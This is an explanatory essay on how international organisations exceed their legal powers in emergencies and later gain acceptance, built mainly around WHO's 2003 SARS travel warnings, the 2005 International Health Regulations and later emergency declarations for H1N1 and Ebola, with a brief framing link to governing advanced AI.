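# How international bodies that exceed their powers in an emergency later gain acceptance, and what this means for governing advanced AI

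## What it means for an international body to exceed its powers

On 2 April 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for public health, advised travellers to consider postponing non-essential trips to Hong Kong and the neighbouring Chinese province of Guangdong. A new pneumonia, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), was spreading in both places. The notice, *Severe acute respiratory syndrome* (2003), presented the advice as a precaution that WHO would reassess as the epidemic changed. According to CIDRAP News' *WHO warns against travel to China as world SARS cases top 2,200*, WHO officials said the organisation had never before issued such advice about particular areas of an infectious disease outbreak. WHO decided without involving the affected governments, and China objected fiercely. In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, the political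 scientist Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) counts ten areas, some in Canada, that WHO eventually covered with such warnings, and finds no prior legal or political authorisation for the warnings.

An international organisation is a body that states set up under a treaty, and it has only the powers those states gave it. In a fast-moving crisis, its officials, or its strongest members acting through it, sometimes go beyond those powers. The other members can then let the new power pass in silence, endorse it, write it into binding rules or take it back. WHO's members wrote a version of the powers it had used during SARS into binding rules in 2005, and organisations dealing with security and finance have made similar moves with more disputed results. An international authority for advanced AI would also begin with powers that its founders wrote down before they had seen the emergency.

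### Conferred powers and implied powers

Unlike states, which have general competence in international law, an international organisation may act only for the purposes, and with the powers, that its founders gave it. Lawyers call this rule the principle of speciality. An act outside those powers is *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers".

One of the plainest statements of the rule concerns WHO. In 1993 the World Health Assembly, WHO's intergovernmental assembly, asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three (International Court of Justice, 1996). The judges accepted that the 22 functions listed in WHO's constitution allow it to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons. But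 those effects are the same whether or not the weapons are used lawfully, so WHO could do all of its work without knowing if their use was lawful, and the question therefore fell outside its activities.

Founding treaties never list everything an organisation will need to do, and international law fills some of the gap with implied powers. The standard authority is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), which the General Assembly requested after a number of UN agents had been attacked or otherwise harmed at work. The Assembly asked whether the UN could bring an international claim against the state responsible, both for its own losses and for the victim's. No provision of the UN Charter gives the organisation the capacity to claim on a victim's behalf.

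The judges reasoned that the UN has to send people on missions in disturbed parts of the world, and that those people need protection to work properly. If they had to rely on their own governments for it, they would be less independent of those governments, and the Charter requires that independence. The judges concluded that the UN must have the power to bring claims on their behalf, because an organisation has the powers that come to it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

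The word "essential" makes this test hard to pass. The same court applied it to WHO in the nuclear weapons case, and WHO failed, partly because the UN system already assigns questions of force and disarmament to other bodies. WHO's travel advice of April 2003, given during an epidemic, looks much easier to defend. It is close to two of the functions listed in WHO's constitution, which include making recommendations on international health matters and, at the end of the list, taking all necessary action to attain the organisation's objective.

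But those functions belong to WHO as a whole. Under the health regulations then in force, its secretariat could publicise only the outbreak information that the affected state had approved, and, as Kreuder-Sonnen points out, granting new powers of this kind was normally the Assembly's role. An organisation can therefore exceed its powers in two ways, which are easy to confuse. It can do something that no part of it may do, or one of its organs can do something that only another organ could have authorised.

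### Emergency powers and the authority leap

Emergency powers are wider discretion that an authority exercises in a crisis and justifies by necessity. Kreuder-Sonnen measures this widening along two dimensions. On the horizontal dimension, an executive body takes on functions that belong to other organs of the same organisation, or escapes a check that another organ would normally apply, as WHO's secretariat did when it bypassed the Assembly. On the vertical dimension, the body's measures reduce the rights of the states, firms or people to whom they apply, such as a person's right to a hearing or a state's right to decide what happens on its territory. For example, China lost control over what the world heard about its outbreak.

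This definition requires that an authority expand its discretion and appeal, openly or by implication, to necessity. The threat need not be real, and nobody need have formally declared an emergency. *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar definition and expressly includes pseudo-crises, which authorities exploit or construct. Including them seems right for studying the subject, since officials give the same reasons whether they invent an emergency or face one. Calling something an emergency power therefore does not settle whether anyone should have used it.

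In that 2021 collection, Astrid Séville objects to using the term "state of exception" for international affairs. The term comes from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who used it to mean setting aside the legal order altogether. Séville sees nothing of the kind in the recent history of liberal democracies or the international arrangements they take part in, and thinks "crisis" would do. Her objection is fair as a complaint about political rhetoric, but it applies less to Kreuder-Sonnen's concept, which ranges from a small interference with procedure to the complete loss of legal protection. WHO's travel advice belongs near the mild end of that range.

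Kreuder-Sonnen calls a sudden, open expansion of this sort an authority leap, to distinguish it from mission creep, the older idea of how organisations outgrow their mandates. Mission creep has two standard explanations. The first is that member states are principals who hire an organisation as their agent. The agent knows more than they do about its daily work and the contract has gaps, and it uses both to depart slightly from its instructions. The second is bureaucratic culture, in which officials come to define problems in ways that call for more of what their organisation does. In both explanations, the change is slow and hard for governments to see.

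A leap is fast and public, and sometimes it has to be public to work. When the European Central Bank bought the bonds of troubled governments in the euro crisis, it could calm the markets only if investors knew about the purchases. Theories of creep describe a conflict between an organisation and its members, but in a leap the organisation and its most powerful members are often on the same side, and the objections come from those its measures are directed at.

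### Why organisations improvise, and who has to let them

Almost every state has some form of emergency constitution, a set of rules fixed in advance about who may declare an emergency, what extra powers follow and what limits remain. Most international organisations have nothing like it. Kreuder-Sonnen's explanation is that the founders of these bodies rarely expected them to become powerful enough to need strong constraints, and that without such constraints there was no reason to write rules for suspending them.

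The UN Security Council is the main exception. Chapter VII of the Charter requires it first to determine that a threat to peace exists, and then sets out the measures it may take. But the Council's members and most scholars do not think of the chapter as an emergency constitution.

Everywhere else, officials improvise, and because no rule permits the exception they make, they have a strong motive to deny that it was legally an exception. They will say that they used their ordinary powers in extraordinary times. This makes later approval harder to interpret, since members may be approving an act that the officials never admitted needed approval.

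Kreuder-Sonnen concludes that an authority leap also requires the consent, at least implicit, of the organisation's most powerful members. Unlike a government, which can fall back on the police when it faces resistance at home, an international organisation depends on its members' willingness to go along, and the strongest can cut its funds or publicly dispute its authority. Kreuder-Sonnen expects the burdens of an authority leap to fall mainly on weaker states.

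This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on theory and on three organisations. Kreuder-Sonnen picked them to show that such leaps happen in very different settings, and concedes that they cannot establish when leaps do or do not occur. SARS is also a difficult case for the claim, because China and Canada are hardly weak. The reply is that WHO's measures were limited in reach, placed no burden on the other powerful states and protected them from a disease. That weakens the condition to something like "no group of powerful members cared enough to stop it". In that form it probably holds, and it still seriously restricts what an organisation can do in a crisis that its strongest members have caused or are profiting from.

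### Legality and legitimacy

Legality concerns whether an organisation had the power to act, and legitimacy concerns whether the people and states subject to the act have good reason to accept it. An act can have one without the other. For example, an unlawful measure may save lives with little harm to anyone, and a lawful one may be so unfair that those subject to it have every reason to resist it.

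Political scientists also divide legitimacy by source. Input legitimacy comes from the participation and consent of those affected, or of their representatives, and output legitimacy comes from results. Emergency measures almost inevitably have little input legitimacy, because they gain speed by cutting consultation, so their defenders nearly always appeal to results. Kreuder-Sonnen's standard for such a defence is proportionality. The measure must be a last resort, and it must achieve something critical that less harmful measures could not. The SARS intervention meets this standard better than the austerity terms that European institutions and the International Monetary Fund imposed on debtor states in the euro crisis.

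Proportionality can justify a measure only while the emergency lasts. For a body to keep the power permanently, Kreuder-Sonnen requires at least some form of democratic legitimacy. Governments do not always separate the case for emergency measures from the case for permanent power. WHO's success against SARS did much to persuade them to make its new role permanent. That is understandable, but good results in one epidemic are limited evidence that the same officials should hold the power in the next, when their advice may be wrong.

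### Five routes to later acceptance

Members can accept an overreach after the event in five ways, and often use several at once. Roughly in order of formality, with the legal force of each:

1. Acquiescence: a member's silence can count as acceptance, but only where the circumstances called for a reaction.
2. Subsequent practice: if the way members apply the treaty shows that they agree on its meaning, anyone interpreting the treaty must take that into account.
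3. A resolution of the members: usually not binding, though it can be evidence of what they all take the treaty to mean.
4. A court ruling: an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice carries weight but binds no one.
5. A treaty or amendment: it binds the states that accept it.

The rule on subsequent practice comes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31(3)(b), anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later practice in applying it if that practice "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". The International Court of Justice used this rule to interpret WHO's constitution in the nuclear weapons case. The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of jurists who codify international law, later set out thirteen conclusions on how the rule works.

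Its twelfth conclusion, on the founding treaties of organisations, says that what an organisation does may reflect its members' agreement about how to read its treaty, and that the organisation's own practice may also contribute to that reading. The commentary gives the example of the Lake Chad Basin Commission, whose members had given it tasks that were not in the original treaty texts. The International Court of Justice considered that practice along with the texts when it determined the commission's purposes, but still found that they did not include settling matters of regional peace and security.

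The weight of a practice depends on how clear and specific it is, and on whether and how the parties repeat it. A single measure in a single crisis carries little weight, and it does not help if only some members take part. Under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter may use practice that falls short of common agreement as a supplementary aid. The International Court of Justice (2026) has restated that such practice differs from practice that establishes common agreement, both in its significance and in the agreement it requires.

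That opinion concerned a 1948 labour convention whose text never mentions strikes. The supervisory bodies of the International Labour Organization (ILO) had gradually read a right to strike into it, despite employers' opposition. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the judges held that the bodies' statements were not themselves practice under Article 31(3)(b), but could carry "great weight" as a supplementary aid. The parallel is loose because the convention is not a founding treaty. Still, the opinion suggests that an organisation's organs can give their own view of the rules some weight by repeating it, but that repetition alone cannot produce the member states' agreement.

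The way parties apply a treaty can help establish what it means, but it is doubtful whether their practice can also change the treaty. The International Law Commission presumes that parties who apply a treaty in a new way mean to interpret it, and notes that states have not generally recognised that practice can amend a treaty. Kreuder-Sonnen takes a looser view, in which conduct that apparently breaks a rule can end up revising it if enough states welcome the result. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because the Commission accepts that practice may widen the range of possible interpretations, including the discretion that a treaty leaves to its parties. Whether practice can support a new power therefore depends on whether that power is a wide interpretation of the existing text or an addition to it, and states that favour the power will naturally describe it as an interpretation.

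The Commission also concluded that parties take no position on what a treaty means if they have merely agreed not to apply it for a time, or have settled on a practical arrangement. Much of what governments tolerate in a crisis fits that description. A state that did not object to WHO's warnings in April 2003 may have accepted a new reading of WHO's powers, or it may just have wanted the epidemic to stop.

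Silence is ambiguous in the same way, but more so. It helps establish agreement only if the parties know of the common understanding and accept it. An authority leap is made openly, so governments can hardly say they did not notice it, as they might with mission creep, and one would expect a state that minded to object. This helps the organisation's case. But people who feel threatened are readier to accept claims of necessity, and a small state may keep quiet because protest is pointless. Acquiescence also leaves open how far the new power reaches and when it ends, and a state that keeps objecting, as China did at first, has not acquiesced.

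Members cannot give an organisation new powers simply by passing a resolution through the correct procedure. In the nuclear weapons case, one argument for WHO was that its request for an advisory opinion must be valid because the World Health Assembly had passed it by the required majority. The International Court of Justice answered that compliance with the rules of form cannot cure an *ultra vires* act. The Court also found that the resolution did not amount to a practice showing agreement among members, since the Assembly had adopted it over opposition as soon as the subject came up. The UN General Assembly had welcomed the request, but the judges treated that only as political support.

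Consensus is better evidence than a majority vote that the parties agree, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. In 2002 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision by "consensus" while Australia formally objected, and the UN's Legal Counsel later advised that a state may join a consensus and still reject the substance of the text. The International Law Commission therefore looks for agreement in substance among all the parties, whatever the procedure. Such agreement can support an interpretation that departs from a treaty's wording. The Treaty on European Union called the common currency the "ecu", but in 1995 the fifteen member governments declared it their agreed and definitive interpretation that the name would be the euro. That required only fifteen governments to agree on a name, and the members of a worldwide organisation will seldom reach the same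 agreement on a contested power.

Courts can settle disputes that governments cannot, but they rule only when asked, and late. The ILO asked the UN's top court in 2023 whether the right to strike is protected and received an answer, which is not legally binding, in May 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected*, 2026). Whoever drafts the question also controls which issues the judges decide. Völkerrechtsblog notes that an early draft of the ILO's request raised the authority of its supervisory bodies, but the final version left this out. A UN agency may also ask only about matters within its own activities, a condition that WHO's request failed to meet in 1996.

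Until a court rules, an international organisation judges for itself whether it is acting within its powers. The International Court of Justice accepted in its 1962 opinion on the costs of UN peacekeeping that each organ must, at least in the first place, determine its own jurisdiction. A court is therefore unlikely to stop an overreach while it is happening, and an opinion in the organisation's favour years later cannot give those subject to the decision the say they lacked when it was made.

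Only a treaty or a formal amendment can plainly create a power that no reading of the old text would support. This route is slow, and even the rules for counting parties can be unclear. In 2011, parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste had to agree on whether "three-fourths of the Parties" meant the parties at the time an amendment was adopted or the current parties. A power that was hard to write into a treaty is also hard to remove, even for states that come to regret it. Treaties also generally apply only from the date they take effect, so the rules that WHO's members adopted in 2005 could authorise later warnings but did not supply the missing authority for the notice of 2 April 2003.

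## The World Health Organization and SARS, 2003 to 2005

### The 1969 Regulations

When SARS appeared, the only binding international rules on infectious disease were the International Health Regulations of 1969. According to Scoop's *Assembly Approves New Health Emergency Regulations* (2005), they originally covered six diseases: cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus. By 2003 only the first three remained. The Regulations limited the trade and travel restrictions that states could impose in response to these diseases. However, the American law professor David Fidler notes in *Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control* (2003) that governments still imposed excessive restrictions.

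WHO needed the affected government's approval to publish, and it could not act on an outbreak until that government had reported it. Governments often didn't report outbreaks because they feared for their trade or prestige. *WHO decides on the exception* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) calls this a de facto national veto. A new pneumonia was not on the list of diseases that governments had to report, so China broke none of these rules by keeping quiet about it.

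WHO's members had agreed in 1995 that the International Health Regulations needed a thorough revision. The secretariat proposed replacing the Regulations' list of diseases with a broader category, any "public health emergency of international concern". The talks made little progress because nobody could find a workable test for which unknown diseases would count, or say in advance what WHO should recommend against them.

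### From the first alert to the Toronto warning

WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), a secretariat report to the World Health Assembly dated 17 May, describes the course of the epidemic. On 11 February China's health ministry told WHO of 305 cases of an acute respiratory syndrome in Guangdong, with five deaths. Three days later WHO heard that the outbreak was coming under control. But a physician who had treated patients in the province fell ill and travelled to Hong Kong, where the physician stayed in a hotel. Investigators later traced the outbreaks in Hanoi, Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto to contact with this one guest.

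At least 43 hospital staff in Hanoi and Hong Kong had an unexplained respiratory disease when WHO issued its first global alert, a modest one, on 12 March. It advised hospitals to isolate similar patients and report them to national authorities. By 15 March WHO had reports of more than 150 cases, and the disease was spreading along air routes. WHO named the disease SARS, called it a worldwide health threat and issued emergency travel recommendations to doctors, health authorities and travellers.

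David Heymann, who then ran WHO's work on communicable diseases, later recalled in an interview that WHO made this decision on a Saturday, before it could speak to all its member governments or its advisory bodies. Staff worried that the rest of the world would not agree. The interview appears in *WHO Travel Advisory*, a chapter in the final report of the SARS Commission, Ontario's public inquiry into the outbreak.

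WHO extended its 2 April warning about Hong Kong and Guangdong to Beijing, the Chinese province of Shanxi and Toronto on 23 April, and to more areas in May. It did not normally criticise its members in public, but it criticised China for suppressing information. In *SARS, Governance and the Globalization of Disease* (2004), Fidler describes how, between mid-February and 17 April, the Chinese government would admit to a problem and appear to cooperate, then try again to hide how far the disease had spread.

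According to the US public health agency CDC, WHO announced on 5 July that all known person-to-person transmission had stopped. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* gives a final count of 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths. *Border Screening for SARS* (St. John, King and colleagues, 2005) records that 251 of those cases and 43 of the deaths were in Canada.

The Toronto warning surprised Canadian officials, and the federal health department sent a formal protest. A senior WHO official told the SARS Commission that WHO had emailed the federal government beforehand, but that the message had been lost or nobody had read it. The Commission could not confirm this. Doctors in Toronto believed the outbreak was already easing.

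WHO's criteria for a travel warning included at least 60 probable cases, the export of cases to other countries, and spread in the community. A Canadian federal review led by Dr Naylor pointed out that nobody had validated these criteria. A big city will reach 60 cases more easily than a small one, and a warning to visitors does not stop infected residents from leaving. Of the six people thought to have carried SARS out of Canada, only one was a visitor going home.

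Toronto had 140 probable cases on the day WHO warned travellers away from it. Singapore had 189 that day, but WHO did not warn against travel there. Some people told Naylor's committee that WHO may have wanted to avoid seeming to favour Toronto over Chinese cities. A WHO official denied to the Commission that politics played any part. Naylor's committee thought that Singapore had managed its outbreak superbly, and that Ontario and the federal government had plainly failed to give WHO a clear picture of Toronto's.

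Ontario's health minister flew to Geneva with a group of experts, Canada agreed to screen passengers at airports, and WHO lifted the warning after a week. The Commission puts Toronto's losses at an estimated $950 million, including $570 million in travel and tourism. That estimate comes from a briefing on the economic impact of SARS as a whole, so it is a poor guide to what the warning itself cost, since many visitors would have avoided a city with a deadly epidemic anyway. Lifting the warning may also have done harm. Officials and hospitals relaxed, and less than a month later a second outbreak emerged from a Toronto hospital where the disease had been spreading unnoticed.

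WHO officials cited the International Health Regulations as their authority for the Toronto warning, according to the Commission. But the Regulations in force did not cover SARS. Heymann was more candid in the later interview, and described the response as a "rollout" of how WHO hoped the Regulations would work in future, although its members had not yet adopted the new rules.

### Information that governments did not control

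WHO could do this only because it no longer depended on governments to learn of outbreaks. Since 1998 it had been building the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which collects reports from official and unofficial sources, including professional networks on the internet. In 2001 the World Health Assembly approved the use of unofficial reports. WHO's sudden move in 2003 therefore built on a smaller change that members had already accepted. News of the Guangdong outbreak leaked by text message, email and the local press, and WHO had its own sources while Beijing was still playing the epidemic down.

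In mid-March WHO set up three linked networks, of virologists, clinicians and epidemiologists. The eleven laboratories in the virology network identified the virus within a month. In daily teleconferences, the epidemiologists refined the case definition and tracked patients who had crossed borders. No single government could have blocked this work by refusing to share samples or data.

WHO still relied on governments for its case counts. In Canada those counts passed from Ontario to the federal government and then to Geneva, with delays at each step, and Ontario sometimes reported to WHO directly. Heymann said every affected country had some similar difficulty between its central and regional governments. The SARS Commission concluded that the Toronto warning seemed to rest partly on wrong information. An organisation may therefore have enough information to issue a general alert but too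 little to assess the outbreak in a particular city.

### Whether the measures contained SARS

In May 2003, WHO reported to its members that the recommendations of 15 March had been a turning point. The places that already had cases by that date (Vietnam, Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto) had the largest outbreaks. After that, according to the report, every country with imported cases, except for provinces in China, either prevented further spread or kept it very low.

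This comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the same report mentions a rapidly growing outbreak in Taiwan. Evidence was also already growing that some patients spread SARS far more than others. If so, many imported cases would have caused no outbreak, with or without a warning, and the places that drew attention first were probably those unlucky enough to receive a patient who infected many others.

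Studies of transmission give better evidence that control measures worked. Using data from Singapore and elsewhere, Lipsitch, Cohen and colleagues (2003) estimated that each case would infect about three other people without control measures. Wallinga and Teunis (2004), in *Different Epidemic Curves for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Reveal Similar Impacts*, compared Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada and found that interventions cut transmission roughly fourfold in each place. That reduction brought new infections per case slightly below one, which was just low enough to end the epidemics. Seasonal change also doesn't easily explain similar falls in both Toronto and tropical Singapore.

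The way SARS spread made it easier to contain. *Evaluation of Border Entry Screening for Infectious Diseases in Humans* explains that people with SARS do not seem to have been infectious before they had symptoms, and were probably most infectious about ten days into the illness. Hospitals could therefore prevent most further infections by isolating patients promptly. Hospitals and national authorities isolated patients and traced and quarantined their contacts. *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003* (Bell, 2004) notes that governments took some measures on WHO's recommendation and others on their own initiative.

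WHO's alerts could speed up the response to SARS. The interval between one SARS case and the cases it caused was eight to ten days, according to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures*. If each case infects three people, starting controls one interval later roughly triples the number of new cases. An alert that led hospitals to isolate patients even a week sooner would have prevented much illness, and the March alerts plausibly did so.

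The case for the April and May travel warnings is much weaker, and these measures had the least legal basis. WHO never warned travellers away from Vietnam or Singapore, yet transmission fell there about as much as it did in Hong Kong and Canada, and Vietnam was the first country to stop local transmission. This comparison is inconclusive, because WHO meant the warnings to keep the disease from crossing borders, not to control it locally. The warnings may also have put pressure on governments. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen report that affected governments protested in public while working to meet WHO's criteria for lifting the warnings.

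Airport checks on arriving passengers achieved very little. Temperature scanners in four Asian locations and Canada checked more than 35 million passengers and found no SARS cases, and health questionnaires from more than 45 million arrivals found four cases.

Kreuder-Sonnen applies the standard of proportionality to the SARS response as a whole. Judged separately, the March alerts easily meet the standard, since they did little harm and probably saved lives. The Toronto warning may well fail it, because it came late, rested on untested criteria and was issued without a serious attempt to talk to the government first.

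### From resolutions to binding rules

Governments had hardly any of this evidence when the World Health Assembly met in May 2003. They had WHO's own account of its success, and they could see that the epidemic was receding in most places outside China and Taiwan. Heymann told the Washington Post that going to the Assembly was a way to see whether countries still accepted WHO's role, so that WHO would know it could do the same next time.

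The secretariat made its request in a WHO paper of 16 May 2003, *Revision of the International Health Regulations*. Its draft allowed the Director-General, "after informing the government concerned", to alert the world to a serious threat and to send a WHO team to conduct on-the-spot studies. On 28 May the members, meeting as the World Health Assembly, adopted an amended version as resolution WHA56.28, also titled *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003). They kept the alerts but required criteria and procedures "jointly developed with Member States". For field studies, they removed the phrase about informing the government, which left a request to collaborate with national authorities. Fidler (2003), in *Developments involving SARS, International Law, and Infectious Disease Control*, suggests they probably removed it because it implied that WHO could enter a country after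 merely giving notice.

The secretariat's draft resolution on SARS fared worse. It described SARS as a global public health emergency, praised WHO's timely recommendations for travellers, and credited WHO's leadership with helping most countries to limit the spread from imported cases. The members left all of this out of resolution WHA56.29, the World Health Assembly's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003). They acknowledged WHO's "crucial role" and urged states to apply its guidelines, including those on international travel, but they also asked the Director-General to review the list of affected areas "through close interactive consultation with the Member States concerned" and to limit the economic damage. These requests look very much like a response to the complaints of China and Canada. The members accepted that WHO could issue warnings, but disliked how it had issued these.

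In its press release, *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003), WHO said the resolution "confirms and underlines" the organization's authority to verify outbreaks from unofficial sources and to investigate them on the spot, but did not mention that a government must agree to the visit. The Washington Post reported that WHO could now begin inspections without a formal invitation. Fidler calls this incorrect, and a WHO spokesman conceded at the time that any country can refuse a visitor entry.

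The Post also reported that WHO had first wanted the new powers written into the Regulations at once, but settled for a resolution because it feared rejection. If that is right, the secretariat chose the weaker instrument to build support for the stronger one. The Assembly adopted the revised Regulations on 23 May 2005, and they entered into force in June 2007.

That took two years from adoption, which is quick for rules meant to bind nearly every state. WHO's constitution makes this speed possible. Under Article 21, the Assembly may adopt regulations on certain subjects, including the international spread of disease. Under Article 22, these regulations bind every member after due notice, except members that reject them or enter reservations within a stated period. For the 2005 Regulations, that period was eighteen months.

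Unlike an ordinary treaty, which binds only the states that join it, the Regulations bind every member state that does not opt out. Australia and Papua New Guinea opted out of the earlier Regulations, according to *Australia's international health relations in 2003*. Silence counts as consent under this rule, as it can with acquiescence, but it is much less ambiguous because the government has a final text and a deadline, and knows that it will be bound if it does nothing.

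The 2005 International Health Regulations gave WHO most of the powers it had improvised during SARS. *The New International Health Regulations and the Federalism Dilemma* explains that the new rules require states to report, within 24 hours, any event that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern, and allow WHO to gather information from sources other than governments. The Director-General decides whether such an emergency exists, a power first used for influenza in 2009, and issues temporary recommendations on how to respond. Before doing either, the Director-General must consider the views of an emergency committee, but chooses its members from a roster of experts and need not follow their advice.

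The members also withheld significant powers from WHO. Before SARS, the secretariat had proposed requiring states to apply the measures WHO recommended in an emergency, as Fidler reported in *Emerging Trends*, but the recommendations in the final text are not binding. According to Verfassungsblog (2020), a blog on constitutional law, states that depart from them must give scientific reasons, which WHO can then assess in public, and this publicity is WHO's strongest tool. WHO also gained no right to enter a country. If a government refuses its help in assessing an outbreak, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the risk is serious enough.

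### Unclear authority or no authority

In June 2003, Fidler wrote that WHO's authority to issue global alerts was unclear, because neither the Regulations nor the constitution expressly provided for them. Every member acquiesced except Canada, which disputed the Toronto warning but not WHO's power to issue warnings. The resolutions then gave WHO important political recognition but no new legal power over its members, because Assembly resolutions do not bind them. Much of WHA56.28 also restated what WHO was already doing. Fidler still thought such resolutions could influence governments and might in time lead to binding law.

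Kreuder-Sonnen finds no authorisation at all for the travel warnings, and so sees a sharper break with the existing rules. WHO's success set a precedent that states later made law, some of them grudgingly. Talks on new rules had stalled for years, and WHO could now cite SARS as the kind of danger the rules had to address and as proof that its methods worked.

The two scholars also differ on China. Fidler counts one objector, Canada, while Kreuder-Sonnen describes fierce Chinese opposition. *China vs the WHO* (2019), another article by Kreuder-Sonnen, helps to explain the difference. China resisted through its conduct without openly rejecting the idea that global health security mattered, and WHO overrode Chinese sovereignty without arguing against sovereignty. A search for legal protests would therefore find Canada's objection but miss most of China's resistance. That resistance weakens Fidler's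 claim of near-universal acquiescence a little, since a government that is withholding data can hardly be said to accept WHO's new role, but China left almost no legal objection on record.

"Unclear" seems the right description of the legal basis for the March alerts, which told hospitals and travellers about a disease without naming a place to avoid. Kreuder-Sonnen's description fits the travel warnings better. The secretariat bypassed both the Assembly and the Executive Board, a smaller body that meets more often and may take emergency measures. Some scholars, as Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen report, defend the warnings as a reading of the constitution in light of its purpose. That is close to the argument for implied powers, but the evidence from Toronto hardly suggests that the warnings were essential.

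Kreuder-Sonnen's claim about precedent needs some qualification too. The plan to cover all international health emergencies was older than SARS, and the first full draft of the new Regulations went out for review just as doctors were recognising the disease. SARS probably had more influence on governments' decision to finally agree than on the content of the agreement. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) similarly claim only that the current Regulations rest partly on the secretariat's "unprecedented self-assertion" in 2003.

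Benvenisti (2020), a legal scholar, argues that states never endorsed WHO's approach, because they had the chance in 2005 and refused to commit themselves to cooperate. This goes too far, since the Director-General can now lawfully declare an emergency and advise against travel to a country that objects. Such travel advice was the most disputed thing WHO did in 2003. But Benvenisti is right that states did not bind themselves to cooperate. WHO had contained SARS with the help of governments that chose to follow its advice, and after 2005 governments were still free to disregard it.

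## The World Health Organization's emergency powers since 2005

The 2005 Regulations created a legal procedure for raising the kind of alarm that WHO had improvised during SARS. WHO has since used it for influenza, polio, Zika, COVID-19, three Ebola outbreaks and two mpox outbreaks, or roughly once every two years. Critics accused WHO of raising the alarm too readily in 2009 and far too late in 2014. Its members have argued about the power ever since but have never revoked it.

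### How WHO declares an emergency

A public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC, is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths, so the Director-General must judge whether an event qualifies.

The Director-General first consults the government of the affected country. If they agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee what to recommend. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee must also advise whether there is an emergency, though the Director-General still decides. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by an affected state. That state can put its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting to do so. These rules appear in the current text of the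 Regulations, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces.

After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for example on isolating patients or screening travellers. They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and they may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. Because the recommendations are not binding, a declaration works mainly by attracting attention and money, and by giving governments a common standard for judging one another.

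### Influenza in 2009 and the charge of overreaction

Director-General Margaret Chan declared the first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 25 April 2009, when a new strain of H1N1 influenza was spreading in Mexico and the United States. On 11 June WHO moved to phase 6, the top of its separate scale for influenza pandemics. Several governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic. Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine.

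Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen argue that WHO's alerts and recommendations pressured states to buy medicines. Suspicion grew because WHO named only the chair of the Emergency Committee, which it said would protect the other members from outside influence. In June 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier guidance on pandemic influenza had done paid work for drug companies that stood to profit from the guidance.

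The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states, held an inquiry. Its rapporteur, the British MP Paul Flynn, concluded in June 2010 that WHO and national authorities had been seriously opaque, wasted public money and caused unjustified fear. WHO published the names of the committee's members that August, when it declared the pandemic over.

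WHO's own review committee reported in May 2011. Its chair was Harvey Fineberg, an American physician, and the Director-General appointed its members under the Regulations. The committee found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions, but it faulted WHO for keeping the names of Emergency Committee members secret, managing conflicts of interest poorly, and having no consistent measure of the disease's severity. WHO now publishes the names and relevant interests of each Emergency Committee's members. In 2013 it also replaced the old pandemic phases with looser guidance that lets each country judge its own risk.

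The declaration of April 2009 is easy to defend, since early reports from Mexico suggested a dangerous disease. The move to phase 6 is harder to defend, because by June WHO itself considered the pandemic moderate, but the scale measured only how far a virus had spread, and governments had tied their purchases to it. The pandemic was also less mild than it seemed. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and researchers later estimated that the true toll was more than ten times higher. The secrecy did the most lasting damage, because WHO could not show that its advisers were independent while it refused to name them.

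### Ebola in 2014 and the UN mission

Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, when the virus was spreading rapidly in three West African countries and had killed nearly 1,000 people. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. TRT World's *Ebola outbreak in DRC declared a global health emergency*, a 2019 report, says internal documents later showed that WHO had delayed partly because officials feared angering the affected governments and hurting their economies. Criticism of WHO's response to the 2009 flu pandemic may also have made officials more cautious, but the documents are more direct evidence that they feared how governments would react.

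In September the UN Security Council called the epidemic a threat to international peace and security. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon proposed a UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), and the General Assembly welcomed the plan within two days. UNMEER was the UN's first emergency health mission. It coordinated the staff, money and supplies of UN agencies from its base in Ghana until July 2015, while WHO kept responsibility for medical advice.

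WHO's members had given it the legal power to raise an alarm, but not the staff or money to run a large operation afterwards. In 2015, an independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, criticised WHO's delay but advised against setting up another full UN mission for future health emergencies. The World Health Assembly chose to strengthen WHO instead. The Assembly created a contingency fund and an emergency workforce (Heath, 2016, *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*).

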